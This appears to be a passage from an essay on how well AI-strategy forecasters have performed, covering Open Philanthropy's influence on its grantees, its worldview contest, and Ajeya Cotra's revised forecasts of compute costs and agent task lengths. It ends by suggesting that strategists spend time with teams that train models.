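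Some of the foundation's staff also tried to avoid influencing grantees. When a researcher at an institute it funded asked one of them for an opinion, the staff member declined, worried that grantees would adjust their views to match the funder's. The researcher found this frustrating. He also acknowledged that some communities deferred to the foundation a great deal, which he attributed more to its reputation for clear thinking than to its money. Either way, agreement among people who defer to the same report is weak evidence, as is agreement among people who share an office.

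A funder that pays people to disagree with it also picks the winners. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change the funder's mind. Yudkowsky complained that all the money went to arguments for later AGI and lower risk, the opposite of how the staff's views later changed. An outside panel that included some of the foundation's harshest critics would have been a better test.

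It isn't clear, though, that the field would have thought better without these reports. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that runs would reach $1 billion by 2025. She expected AI overall to progress too slowly, but her spending forecast was much closer than theirs. Most people at the time weren't making checkable forecasts.

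### Strategists who don't build AI

Someone who trained models every day would probably have caught Cotra's mistake about algorithms. A strategist who relies on one paper about image recognition can't easily tell whether it represents the field. Outside reviewers only partly solve this, because they tend to comment on what the author has written most about, and Cotra had written least about the most important number.

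But specialists made similar mistakes. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on standard tests and checked them with some very good forecasters who specialised in AI. Progress surprised these forecasters too. The better ones stood out mainly by adjusting quickly after the first surprise.

Cotra's record since then supports the same point. On 14 January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The next month METR, which she had joined, estimated that a new model could already manage 12-hour tasks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She was still too conservative while working beside the people who run the tests, but she found out within weeks, whereas nobody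 clearly corrected the mistake in her 2020 report for about two years.

An employer could arrange this by having its strategists spend one month in six with a team that trains or tests models. They would still make bad forecasts, but they would be much less likely to keep defending them for years.
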